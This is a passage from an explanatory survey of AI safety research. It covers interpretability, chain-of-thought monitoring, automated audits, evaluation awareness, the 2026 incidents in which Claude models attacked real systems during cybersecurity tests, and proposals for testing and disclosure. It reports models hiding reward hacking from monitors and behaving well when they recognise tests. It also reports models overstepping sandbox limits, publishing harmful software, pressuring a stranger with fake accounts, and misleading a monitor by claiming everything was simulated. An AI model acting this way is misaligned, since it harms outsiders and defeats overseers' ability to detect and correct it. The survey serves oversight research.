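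In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested some of these ideas on one Qwen model. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron responses in its specialized sections, its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons, which another model used to predict with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage. However, the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier.

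inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the first test on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9 percent rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about 20 times as many per token. Even if every neuron has a clear label, someone who wants to explain one prediction has much more to read in a large model.

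Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a related but narrower conclusion at Anthropic. Earlier researchers had mostly studied what makes a neuron respond. Shone and Dunlap studied what it then adds to the residual stream, using the "J-lens", which *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes as a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. One neuron in a Llama model responded to a question about a password-cracking program and to one about the fourth Gospel. In both cases it added the name John, which connects the program, John the Ripper, to the Gospel of John.

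In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. A neuron could still add different concepts on different occasions. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two views. She expects models to compress concepts into overlapping patterns in the residual stream, where space is limited, but not in the neurons.

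If neurons are as readable as this suggests, developers could inspect them without first training an SAE. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons selected to detect harmful text usually did so better than a keyword search, but less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Neurons also worked about as well as trained methods for steering models, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviors.

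### Building a network to be readable

The methods above start with a finished model. OpenAI instead tried to train models that are easier to read in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to thousands of others. The researchers trained small language models while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

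They then gave the models simple tasks and removed every part that a task did not need. One task was to close quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining circuit was small enough to describe in a few sentences. One neuron detects that there is a quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double marks. A later part of the network uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end.

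The researchers could test this explanation in two ways. The circuit still did the task after they removed the rest of the model, and the model failed after they removed only the circuit. Explanations of ordinary models rarely pass such a strict test.

However, the sparse models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and they were far less capable than the models people use. At a given size, fewer connections made a model easier to read but less capable. Making models larger improved this trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They suggested that a sparse model could also help explain an ordinary one, which may be the more practical use. For now, no developer could build a leading product this way, so Rudin's advice to use readable models for important decisions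 is hard to apply to language models.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Another readable part of some models is the reasoning they write before answering, which developers have so far kept readable at a much lower cost. This reasoning is usually in ordinary language, so a person or another model can check it for signs of cheating or harmful plans. The check works only if the written reasoning reflects what drives the model's behavior, a property researchers call faithfulness.

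A model can give a false account of its own work without intending to deceive. When Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one path estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. It had learned that explanation from text, separately from learning how to add.

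*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, April 2025) measured how often models mention, in their written reasoning, a hint that influenced their answer. The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favored option C. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had presumably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of such cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent.

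A second experiment was more worrying for anyone who wants to detect reward hacking. The researchers trained a model in six settings where it could earn a high score by choosing a wrong answer that a hint pointed to, and it learned to do so more than 99 percent of the time. In five of the six settings, its reasoning mentioned this strategy less than 2 percent of the time.

However, a hint that gives away the answer is so easy to use that the model doesn't need to write anything about it. Harder tasks are different because information passes through a fixed number of layers for each token, which limits how many steps a model can take in a row before it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. In August 2025, METR, an organization that tests AI models, changed the experiment so that models had to do some work to use the hint, and found that their reasoning nearly always showed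 that they had used it. Anthropic reported a compatible result in October 2025. It tried to train models to pursue a malicious task undetected, but they could not get past a monitor that read both their reasoning and their outputs.

Written reasoning could also contain a hidden code. To look for one, Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet to use paraphrased versions of its reasoning. Paraphrasing would break a code that depended on particular words, but the model performed as well as before, which suggests it was not using one.

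Monitoring the chain of thought is therefore better suited to catching complicated plans than to showing every influence on an answer. A user's flattery or a clue in the question may influence a model even if its written reasoning doesn't mention it. If the reasoning contains no plan for a long attack on a computer system, that is stronger evidence that the model did not plan one, provided it could not have done so without writing.

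### Keeping the reasoning readable

Whether written reasoning stays useful depends partly on how developers design and train their models. They could build models that pass long lists of numbers instead of words from one step of reasoning to the next. This might be more efficient, but nobody could read the reasoning directly.

Training can also make reasoning less useful for monitoring even when it is still in words. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that a model often wrote openly about its plans to cheat on programming tasks. Penalizing such thoughts during training reduced cheating somewhat at first, but with enough training the model learned to cheat without mentioning it. Because the penalty applied to what the monitor could see, the model could avoid it as well by hiding its plans as by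 giving up cheating. Baum's analysis of imperfect monitors describes the same problem, but here the developer also loses the best means of noticing it.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, published in July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organizations called readable reasoning a new but fragile opportunity for safety. They said developers could lose it through changes in training or architecture, perhaps without noticing. They asked developers to measure how well monitors can use a model's reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train and release models.

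Anthropic tries hard not to train on chains of thought, but in the spring of 2026 it found that it had accidentally done so in some runs. The cause was several incorrect settings in the software that runs the training tasks, where messy code had built up over time.

When Anthropic rebuilt this software, it added technical measures to make the mistake less likely. It later introduced a classifier to stop models from trying to break out of their training environments. This raised a related problem because a model that loses reward whenever the classifier reacts might learn to evade it. Anthropic therefore modified the version it uses in training to avoid rewarding evasion.

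Readable reasoning may become less informative even if no developer makes such a mistake. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The institute warned in December 2026 that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could get worse as AI develops. There are already signs of this. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

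These findings weaken the argument that a model has to write down its plans for difficult tasks, because models can do a growing set of tasks without written reasoning. They are also the main reason Lindsey gives for monitoring activations directly. Even if a developer does not base rewards on the chain of thought, it can stop being useful as evidence if the model no longer needs to write down its plans.

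## Auditing a model's behaviour before release

If a model can solve hard problems without writing out its reasoning, developers have to rely more on watching what it does. In a behavioural audit, they put a finished or nearly finished model into invented situations where a suspected fault could appear, and study how it behaves. Unlike an ordinary test with fixed questions, an audit changes in response to what the model does.

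People can run audits by hand, but playing out one long scenario convincingly takes a lot of time. Developers increasingly use other AI models to do most of the auditing.

### How an automated audit works

Petri, which Anthropic released as an open-source tool in 2025, is a widely used example. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, describe how it works. One model, the auditor, tests another, the target, and a third model acts as judge. Suppose a developer suspects that its coding model claims to have run tests that it skipped. An audit could go like this:

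1. A person writes a short "seed instruction" for the auditor, such as "find out whether the target reports work it has not done".
2. The auditor invents a setting, perhaps a small company with a product due that evening, and writes the messages the target receives.
3. When the target tries to open a file or run a test, the auditor makes up the result. It might reply that the testing program has crashed.
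4. If the target behaves well, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else, such as an impatient manager.
5. The judge reads the transcript, the full record of the conversation, and scores it from 1 to 10 for various kinds of bad behavior.
6. People read the most worrying transcripts and change one detail at a time to find the cause. After a repair, they run the same scenarios on the new version.

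Petri 2.0 came with 181 seed instructions. Anthropic uses a more elaborate version internally and reports the results in every system card.

The scores depend on the judge and the auditor as well as the target. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared possible judges' scores with human ratings of 65 transcripts. A judge that scored one kind of behavior at a time agreed more closely with the human ratings than one that scored everything at once, which is Petri's default. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that results can also change with the background material the auditor receives, such as real code. A developer comparing two versions of a model should therefore use the same audit setup for both.

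Anthropic has described how audits could guide training. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, researchers quickly look for the approximate cause, then return to an earlier copy of the model and try again, as they did with Mythos Preview. If repeated attempts fail in the same way, they change their plans. Developers should reserve some scenarios for a final check, because a model can learn to pass particular tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with the blackmail scenarios.

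### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could pass an audit and still misbehave in real use.

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often the audited model writes that it suspects a test. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite earlier audits in which some models did so 17 to 21 percent of the time. These figures are a lower bound on awareness, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

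Another measure, the realism win rate, shows how well a model can distinguish an audit from real use when asked. Researchers give a copy of the target two transcripts, one of each, and ask which is more realistic. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which it chooses the audit. If it could not tell them apart, it would choose the audit about half the time. This measure is probably closer to an upper bound on evaluation awareness, since a model may recognize a test when asked but not think about it while working.

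Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to raise the win rate by making audits more realistic. Before each of its turns, the auditor drafted four possible actions, and a copy of the target criticized each draft twice. The auditor revised the drafts, and the copy chose the most realistic one.

| Target | Realism win rate, ordinary Petri | Realism win rate, with revision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
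| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

The revision helped every time, but all four models could still usually identify the audit. Most strikingly, GPT-5.5 very rarely wrote that it suspected a test, yet when asked, it picked out the ordinary audits 99 percent of the time. A developer who counted only written suspicions would have missed this ability.

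A short calculation shows why a clean audit may then mean little. Let $f$ be how often a fault appears when the model takes a situation to be real, and $a$ the share of audits it recognizes. Suppose it always behaves well in those. The chance that $n$ independent audits reveal nothing is

$$\big(1 - (1-a)f\big)^n.$$

A model may have a fault that appears 10 percent of the time, but never when the model detects that it is being audited. If it detects none of the audits, the chance that 200 audits all miss the fault is less than one in a billion. If it detects 95 percent of them, the chance rises to 37 percent. If it detects all of them, no number of audits will reveal the fault.

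Greater realism also changes which faults an audit finds. In the ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 often took drastic, unrequested steps, such as emailing a regulator after discovering wrongdoing. The more realistic scenarios had less pressure and usually included a person it could consult. GPT-5.5 raised its concerns with that person instead, and its score for worrying behavior fell. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose. It refused openly harmful requests in the ordinary audits, but it sometimes went along with harm that was part of routine work, even after noticing the problem in its reasoning.

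When Ahlqvist and colleagues instead used a similar amount of computing power on longer audits with more attempts, they found more worrying behavior, but the transcripts were less realistic. They recommend longer audits for finding as many faults as possible, and realistic ones when developers worry that a model is behaving well only because it is being tested.

Testers can also start from real work. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a method in which an auditor takes over a real session partway through and continues it. In 900 of these audits, no target stated outright that it was being tested. The continuations were about as realistic as the sessions they came from, while Petri audits of the same faults were less realistic. The method needs records of real sessions, so it suits familiar kinds of work better than untried uses.

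### Four exercises that reached real systems

The incidents of 2026 were a severe test of these methods because they showed what models did on real computers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, describes four incidents involving four Claude models. Each model was doing a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional organization's computers. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In all four, the model gained access to systems belonging to people or companies unconnected to the exercise. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed.

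Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. In August, the company found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of tests and training. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, or about 2 percent, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

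This is a good sign that the search could recognize incidents like the four already known, but weaker evidence that no other kind of serious incident occurred, especially since a model's own reasoning can mislead an AI reviewer. When Anthropic gave the Mythos 5 transcript to one of its existing monitors, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because Mythos 5 had written that everything was simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

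In July, Anthropic had said that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It later concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. In September it named two faults:

- **Biased reasoning:** a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is already doing.
- **Recklessness:** a model keeps trying to complete its task even when this could cause harm.

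The evidence for biased reasoning in Mythos 5 is fairly strong. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, the copies classified 79 percent as signs of a real system. But during the incident, Mythos 5 clearly drew that conclusion after only about 1 percent of its actions.

### Changing one detail at a time

To investigate the causes of the incidents, Anthropic restarted models from points in the transcripts, changing one detail each time. Claude Opus 4.7 had found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. The table shows how often, after each change, it went on to use the real company's systems, even just to read pages.

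| Change to the transcript | Used the company's systems |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| An instruction from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 had already recognized that the company was real, so more evidence of this made little difference. Better evidence about permission had a much larger effect because the model had assumed that the company had agreed to take part. This suggests that a fix should teach the model to check for permission.

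With Mythos 5, by contrast, evidence that the internet was real made the model more likely to write that it might be real, but did not clearly change what the model did. Anthropic also tried reminding it to use only the systems named in its task. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40 percent of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent activity made it more inclined to continue.

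These experiments begin by showing the model a history of harmful actions, which may be part of the reason it continues. They are therefore better for comparing possible causes than for estimating how often a model would start such an attack.

### What the earlier audits had missed

Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The audits had found milder forms of both faults. For example, Claude Fable 5 justified joining in price-fixing during a business test, which it had previously called unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview recklessly searched a computer for users' login details.

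The company had never tested a cybersecurity exercise in which some signs suggested it was real, others suggested it was simulated, and the task could not be solved within its permitted scope. A model could pass a test with either feature alone and still fail when both were present, as with the combinations of small errors in the aircraft example.

The incidents were also very long, with each run lasting about 10 to 34 hours. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions in its one run, but Ahlqvist and colleagues limited their ordinary audits to 30 auditor turns. Anthropic is now adapting its tests to include impossible tasks, groups of agents and runs of thousands of turns.

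Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5 had produced one weak warning sign. The company had trained two versions of the model, but only one was trained on tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, such as an impossible task that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Employees found the version trained without these tasks much more usable. It did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

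This was partly a problem of deciding how to act on uncertain evidence. The audits measured a small difference between two versions, but their scenarios did not show how much it could matter on a long, impossible task. More runs of the same scenarios could have measured the difference more precisely without showing how much it could matter on such a task.

### Newer models in the same situation

Anthropic has since added simulations based on the incidents to its standard pre-release tests. In one, the only solution to a capture-the-flag task lies outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. In another simulation, models worked on ordinary coding tasks that they could not finish without testing or breaking through the limits of their restricted environment.

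| Model | Severe harm in the capture-the-flag test | Tried to leave the restricted environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The two newest models in the table did much better than Mythos 5 on both tests. But Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in one of the incidents, caused severe harm less often than either of the newest models in the capture-the-flag test. Much of the apparent progress on that test therefore comes from comparing them with Mythos 5, which did badly.

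The percentages also don't measure how often the models would cause harm in real use. The auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior, and nobody knows how often real users give a model an impossible task of this kind. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 caused severe harm only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. A model might be more careful with real computers, or it might wrongly decide that they are simulated too, as Mythos 5 did.

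Evaluation awareness can distort results in either direction. A model may behave better than usual if it suspects researchers are testing its values, or worse if it thinks the computers it is attacking aren't real.

### A second investigation

A separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in July 2026 provides evidence from outside Anthropic. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access in its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise's scope that affected real people and organizations. In the most serious run, it tried to get harmful code into a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the stranger. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) notes that the attempt caused no real-world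 harm.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated this situation at the institute without internet access. During long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the software's owner was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

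With about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. Even with 16 edits, it continued the attack in every run when the researchers let it work. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the owner was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

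Asking a model whether an action is wrong takes auditors much less effort than simulating hours of work, but the answer may not predict what the model will do.

Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception and never attacked. After reading its transcripts, Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often recognized that it might be in an alignment test, so its good behavior is hard to interpret. They left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognized simulations too often for them to trust the results.

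Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation, because some models say this in real use too. This seems right, since developers could otherwise dismiss almost any bad result because the model had recognized the test, while still accepting the model's good ones.

### Testing before employees use the model

Audits traditionally come shortly before release. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), UK AISI says that rapid progress has outpaced several ways of managing risk, with "risks now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". The institute wants to help the industry develop better practices but does not propose to make them compulsory.

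METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) made a similar case almost two years earlier. Before the public has access to a model, employees could misuse it, it could act against its developer's wishes, or someone could steal its weights. METR agreed that testing before release can prevent many harms, but wanted developers to test for dangerous abilities earlier and forecast them before training.

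Delaying only public release does little about these risks. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30, 2026, so that safety and security measures could keep up. *Beware delaying public deployment* had warned against delaying public release without also delaying development and internal use.

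In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (November 2026) proposed a fixed testing period before a developer's own staff could use a model. The developer would send an auditor a short digital fingerprint that identified the exact weights. For a set number of days afterward, the developer could use that version only for safety testing. Lawmakers would set the period, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. The rule would apply to models substantially more capable than the last one to complete the wait. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one version, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

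The main drawback is that researchers would have to work with older models. If a developer tested each new version while training the next, a 10-day rule would keep its staff about 10 days behind without making new versions less frequent. A 90-day rule would keep them about three months behind, which could be a serious disadvantage against competitors in countries without the rule. It would also delay safety research that needed the new model for anything other than testing.

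annawang would let training continue during the wait. Blocking it would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and improvements in training methods could pile up and then produce a larger jump in ability. But allowing it means that a developer could train for weeks on top of a fault that the tests had not yet found.

Ten days is also short by current standards. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most methods of evaluating a model. METR had access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025 and actively tested it for three of those weeks. Testers can run many audits at once, but finding a cause takes several rounds because each experiment depends on the last. If every round included a run as long as the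 longest in Anthropic's incidents, 10 days would allow about seven rounds, with no time to read the results. annawang suggests the period may need to grow as faults become harder to find quickly, such as those involving long tasks, memory or large groups of agents.

In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposes a simpler rule that developers could use only publicly released models for their internal research. Outsiders could then see what the developers were working with. Brinton estimates that Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its public ones by an average of about 5 points on an index of AI ability between February and September 2026. The rule would remove this gap, but it would also give developers a strong reason to release powerful models before they had finished testing them.

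*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes testing and auditing among its five principles for legislation, along with limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

None of these rules would make the testing itself safe. The incidents all happened during tests, and a longer testing period would give a dangerous model more time in test environments. After its own incident, UK AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. It resumed most testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering how it designs tests (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

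A fixed period also does not determine what result would justify using the model. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal use of a model that had got around its environment's restrictions, and had restored access weeks later. *openai has already ended an internal pause* describes a literature search for the conditions that must be met before a developer ends such a pause. Apart from standards for protecting weights from theft, the search found no clear conditions, only phrases such as reducing risk to "an acceptable level".

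## Recording and disclosing the evidence for safety

Outsiders can judge whether a developer has made a risk acceptable only if the developer recorded what it did and shares the records. The developer needs the records too. Anthropic could undo the unwanted behaviors that Mythos Preview learned because staff had saved an earlier copy of the model. The company could look for further incidents months later because it had kept hundreds of millions of transcripts.

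### What to write down

Most records are much easier to make at the time than to reconstruct later. The table lists some of them with the kind of error each can expose.

| Record | Error it can expose |
|---|---|
| Where each group of training examples came from | X-rays with and without COVID-19 came from different sources |
| Decisions that shaped the outcomes in the data | Pneumonia patients with asthma did well because hospitals gave them intensive care |
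| Hazards considered, and the assumptions behind them | Nobody allowed for false signals from a lander's legs |
| Warnings about training tasks, and who dismissed them | Reviewers left flawed tasks in training |
| The full setup of each test | Two versions of a model got different scores because the auditor had changed |
| Reasons for releasing one version and not another | Staff preferred a more usable version that did slightly worse in safety tests |

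Developers should also record the tests they discard. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5 percent chance of passing a weak test by luck. If a team tries 20 such tests and the results are independent, the model's chance of passing at least one is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64 percent. A reader who sees only the pass will think it is much stronger evidence of safety than it is.

### From datasheets to risk reports

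In the 2018 paper *Datasheets for Datasets*, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that the creators of a dataset answer standard questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected it and which uses to avoid. They modeled the datasheet on the sheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. Anyone who filled one in for the COVID-19 X-rays would have had to record that the positive and negative images came from different sources.

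Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and others followed in 2019 with model cards, short documents about a trained model's intended uses and test results. They wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people. A card for the bank's mortgage algorithm would have listed its decisions by race, and the gap would have been visible before launch.

System cards, which AI companies now publish with major models, are much longer and also cover the safeguards around a model. That matters for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which differ mainly in their safeguards. Risk reports give a company's overall judgment of how dangerous its models and practices are. They are most useful when they include unflattering details, such as Anthropic's admission that it had not measured how well its review of training tasks worked.

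Companies still choose most of what goes into these documents, which makes them hard to compare. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns them into trading cards so that readers can compare models side by side and look for gaps in the reporting.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton, scores each company on how transparent it is about 100 aspects of how it builds its models, how the models work and how people use them. In the first edition in 2023, the highest scores among the ten companies were only 47 to 54 out of 100, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

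The latest transparency scores, from December 2025, average 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier (*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31. But the researchers had changed the questions since the previous edition, which may explain some of the decline.

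Companies that sell mainly to other businesses did far better. On "upstream" matters, which include training data, four such companies averaged about five times as many points as the other nine, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Business customers may demand more documentation. The best-known AI companies ranked in the middle, and the index's researchers suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

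The index measures disclosure, so a company could score well by describing a dangerous model thoroughly. The scores also predate the incidents of 2026 and the detailed reports that followed.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument is needed because records alone do not establish whether a system is safe enough. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and other dangerous industries followed.

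*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a safety case usually consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a test result, establishes facts. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

The hospital with the triage model could claim that, on crowded nights, urgent patients are left waiting no more often with the model's advice than they were when nurses decided on their own. It could support this claim with several smaller ones. The figures here are invented.

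| Smaller claim | Evidence | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement errors almost never lead to a wrong "can wait" | No such change in 10,000 altered patient records | The records are a random sample of last year's patients, and this year's are similar |
| Nurses notice outdated advice | They noticed it in 57 of 60 simulated cases | The simulation was as hectic as a crowded night |
| The model gives no advice if a required measurement is missing | A proof about the program that checks for missing values | The hospital runs exactly that program |

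A critic can accept all the evidence and still reject the case. If nurses in the simulation knew someone was watching, their 57 successes are weak evidence of how nurses would act on a real night. By the rule of three, the 10,000 records are compatible with about 3 wrong recommendations per 10,000 patients. The three smaller claims do not establish the main one, because none of them compares the model with the nurses. Writing out the argument makes these gaps easier to find.

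Lee and colleagues think this method is harder to apply to AI, partly because developers discover many of a model's abilities after training. There may also be no agreed right answer to test against, so comparison with an existing system is the best available standard. And if the hospital builds on another company's language model, that company may update the model without notice, and the evidence would then describe a system the hospital no longer uses.

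### Safe by design or safe on inspection

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases for the most capable AI models are flawed because they mostly justify a release after the developer has finished the model. In aerospace, the safety case begins with development and continues until the system goes out of service. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

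Feakins and colleagues trace the problem to influential early work on AI safety cases, which concentrated on the decision to deploy. They would have safety cases also cover earlier decisions, such as changing the pretraining data to limit knowledge of weapons, or considering whether a new architecture would make a model's reasoning unreadable before building it. They also found basic errors in how safety cases are constructed. One published template gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but omits the argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

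Hacker-Opus supports their main point. Behavioral tests barely revealed its fault, but a record of its flawed training tasks would have given a reviewer good reason to worry.

The comparison with aircraft has limits. An aircraft engineer can usually explain why a design decision makes a failure less likely, but an AI developer that filters its training data has to test the model to find out how much dangerous knowledge is left. A safety case that covers the whole of development would therefore depend heavily on tests of the finished model.

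Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a different objection. Feakins and colleagues report that he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they distort people's judgment, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Someone whose job is to argue that a model is safe has a reason to look for supporting facts and explain away the others.

Feakins and colleagues reply that this is an old criticism within safety engineering, where people call the result "paper safety". They think it applies to documents written to confirm a decision, whereas a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development.

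Starting earlier answers only part of the objection. It gives the writers more chances to act on bad news, but it does not change who employs them or which conclusion their employer wants. The Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft had a safety case when one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway".

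A second team could write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. But they add that risk cases were originally proposed to replace safety cases, so the ministry's decision is weak evidence against using the two together.

### Evidence before verification

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, mainly criticizes companies for making claims about losing control of AI that are too general and imprecise for outsiders to confirm or disprove. No company's public claims cover all the important questions. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on an alignment test, people outside the company often cannot tell whether training taught it to behave well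 or only to pass the test.

The claim "the model poses a low risk" does not give other companies an experiment to repeat. Anthropic, by contrast, reported how many more of Mythos 5's actions a monitor flagged when it could not read the model's reasoning, and another company can run the same experiment on its own monitor.

Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more concrete evidence first, and to publish as much of it as they can. Publication would let competitors learn details that law and rivalry make hard to share privately. Independent scientists, who gain less from fast progress than company staff do, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the investigators, making it harder for a company to hire friendly ones.

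Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, prefers to start from a developer's safety claims. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes assessments that try to verify or falsify them. This approach can work alongside Cotra's open-ended investigation if the claims are narrow enough. An assessor can check, for example, whether a monitor covers every internal agent. Open-ended investigation seems better for the claim that a model has no hidden goals, because nobody knows which test would settle it.

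### Assessors inside the company

Outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and not much time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models broke into other organizations' systems. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits the companies for reporting this but points out that people outside the labs had no way to discover or verify what had happened.

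*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent assessors much the same access as employees, usually in the company's offices. Regulators already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. The assessors could inspect monitoring systems, interview staff and read incident reports. They could also examine models throughout development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development.

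There have been two trials. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. The investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which often made mistakes.

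Assessors can have access to a company and still lack the information they need. For example, an assessor who sees only the transcripts that staff have selected cannot tell how often the model misbehaves. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make evaluation results useful now that companies have promised access.

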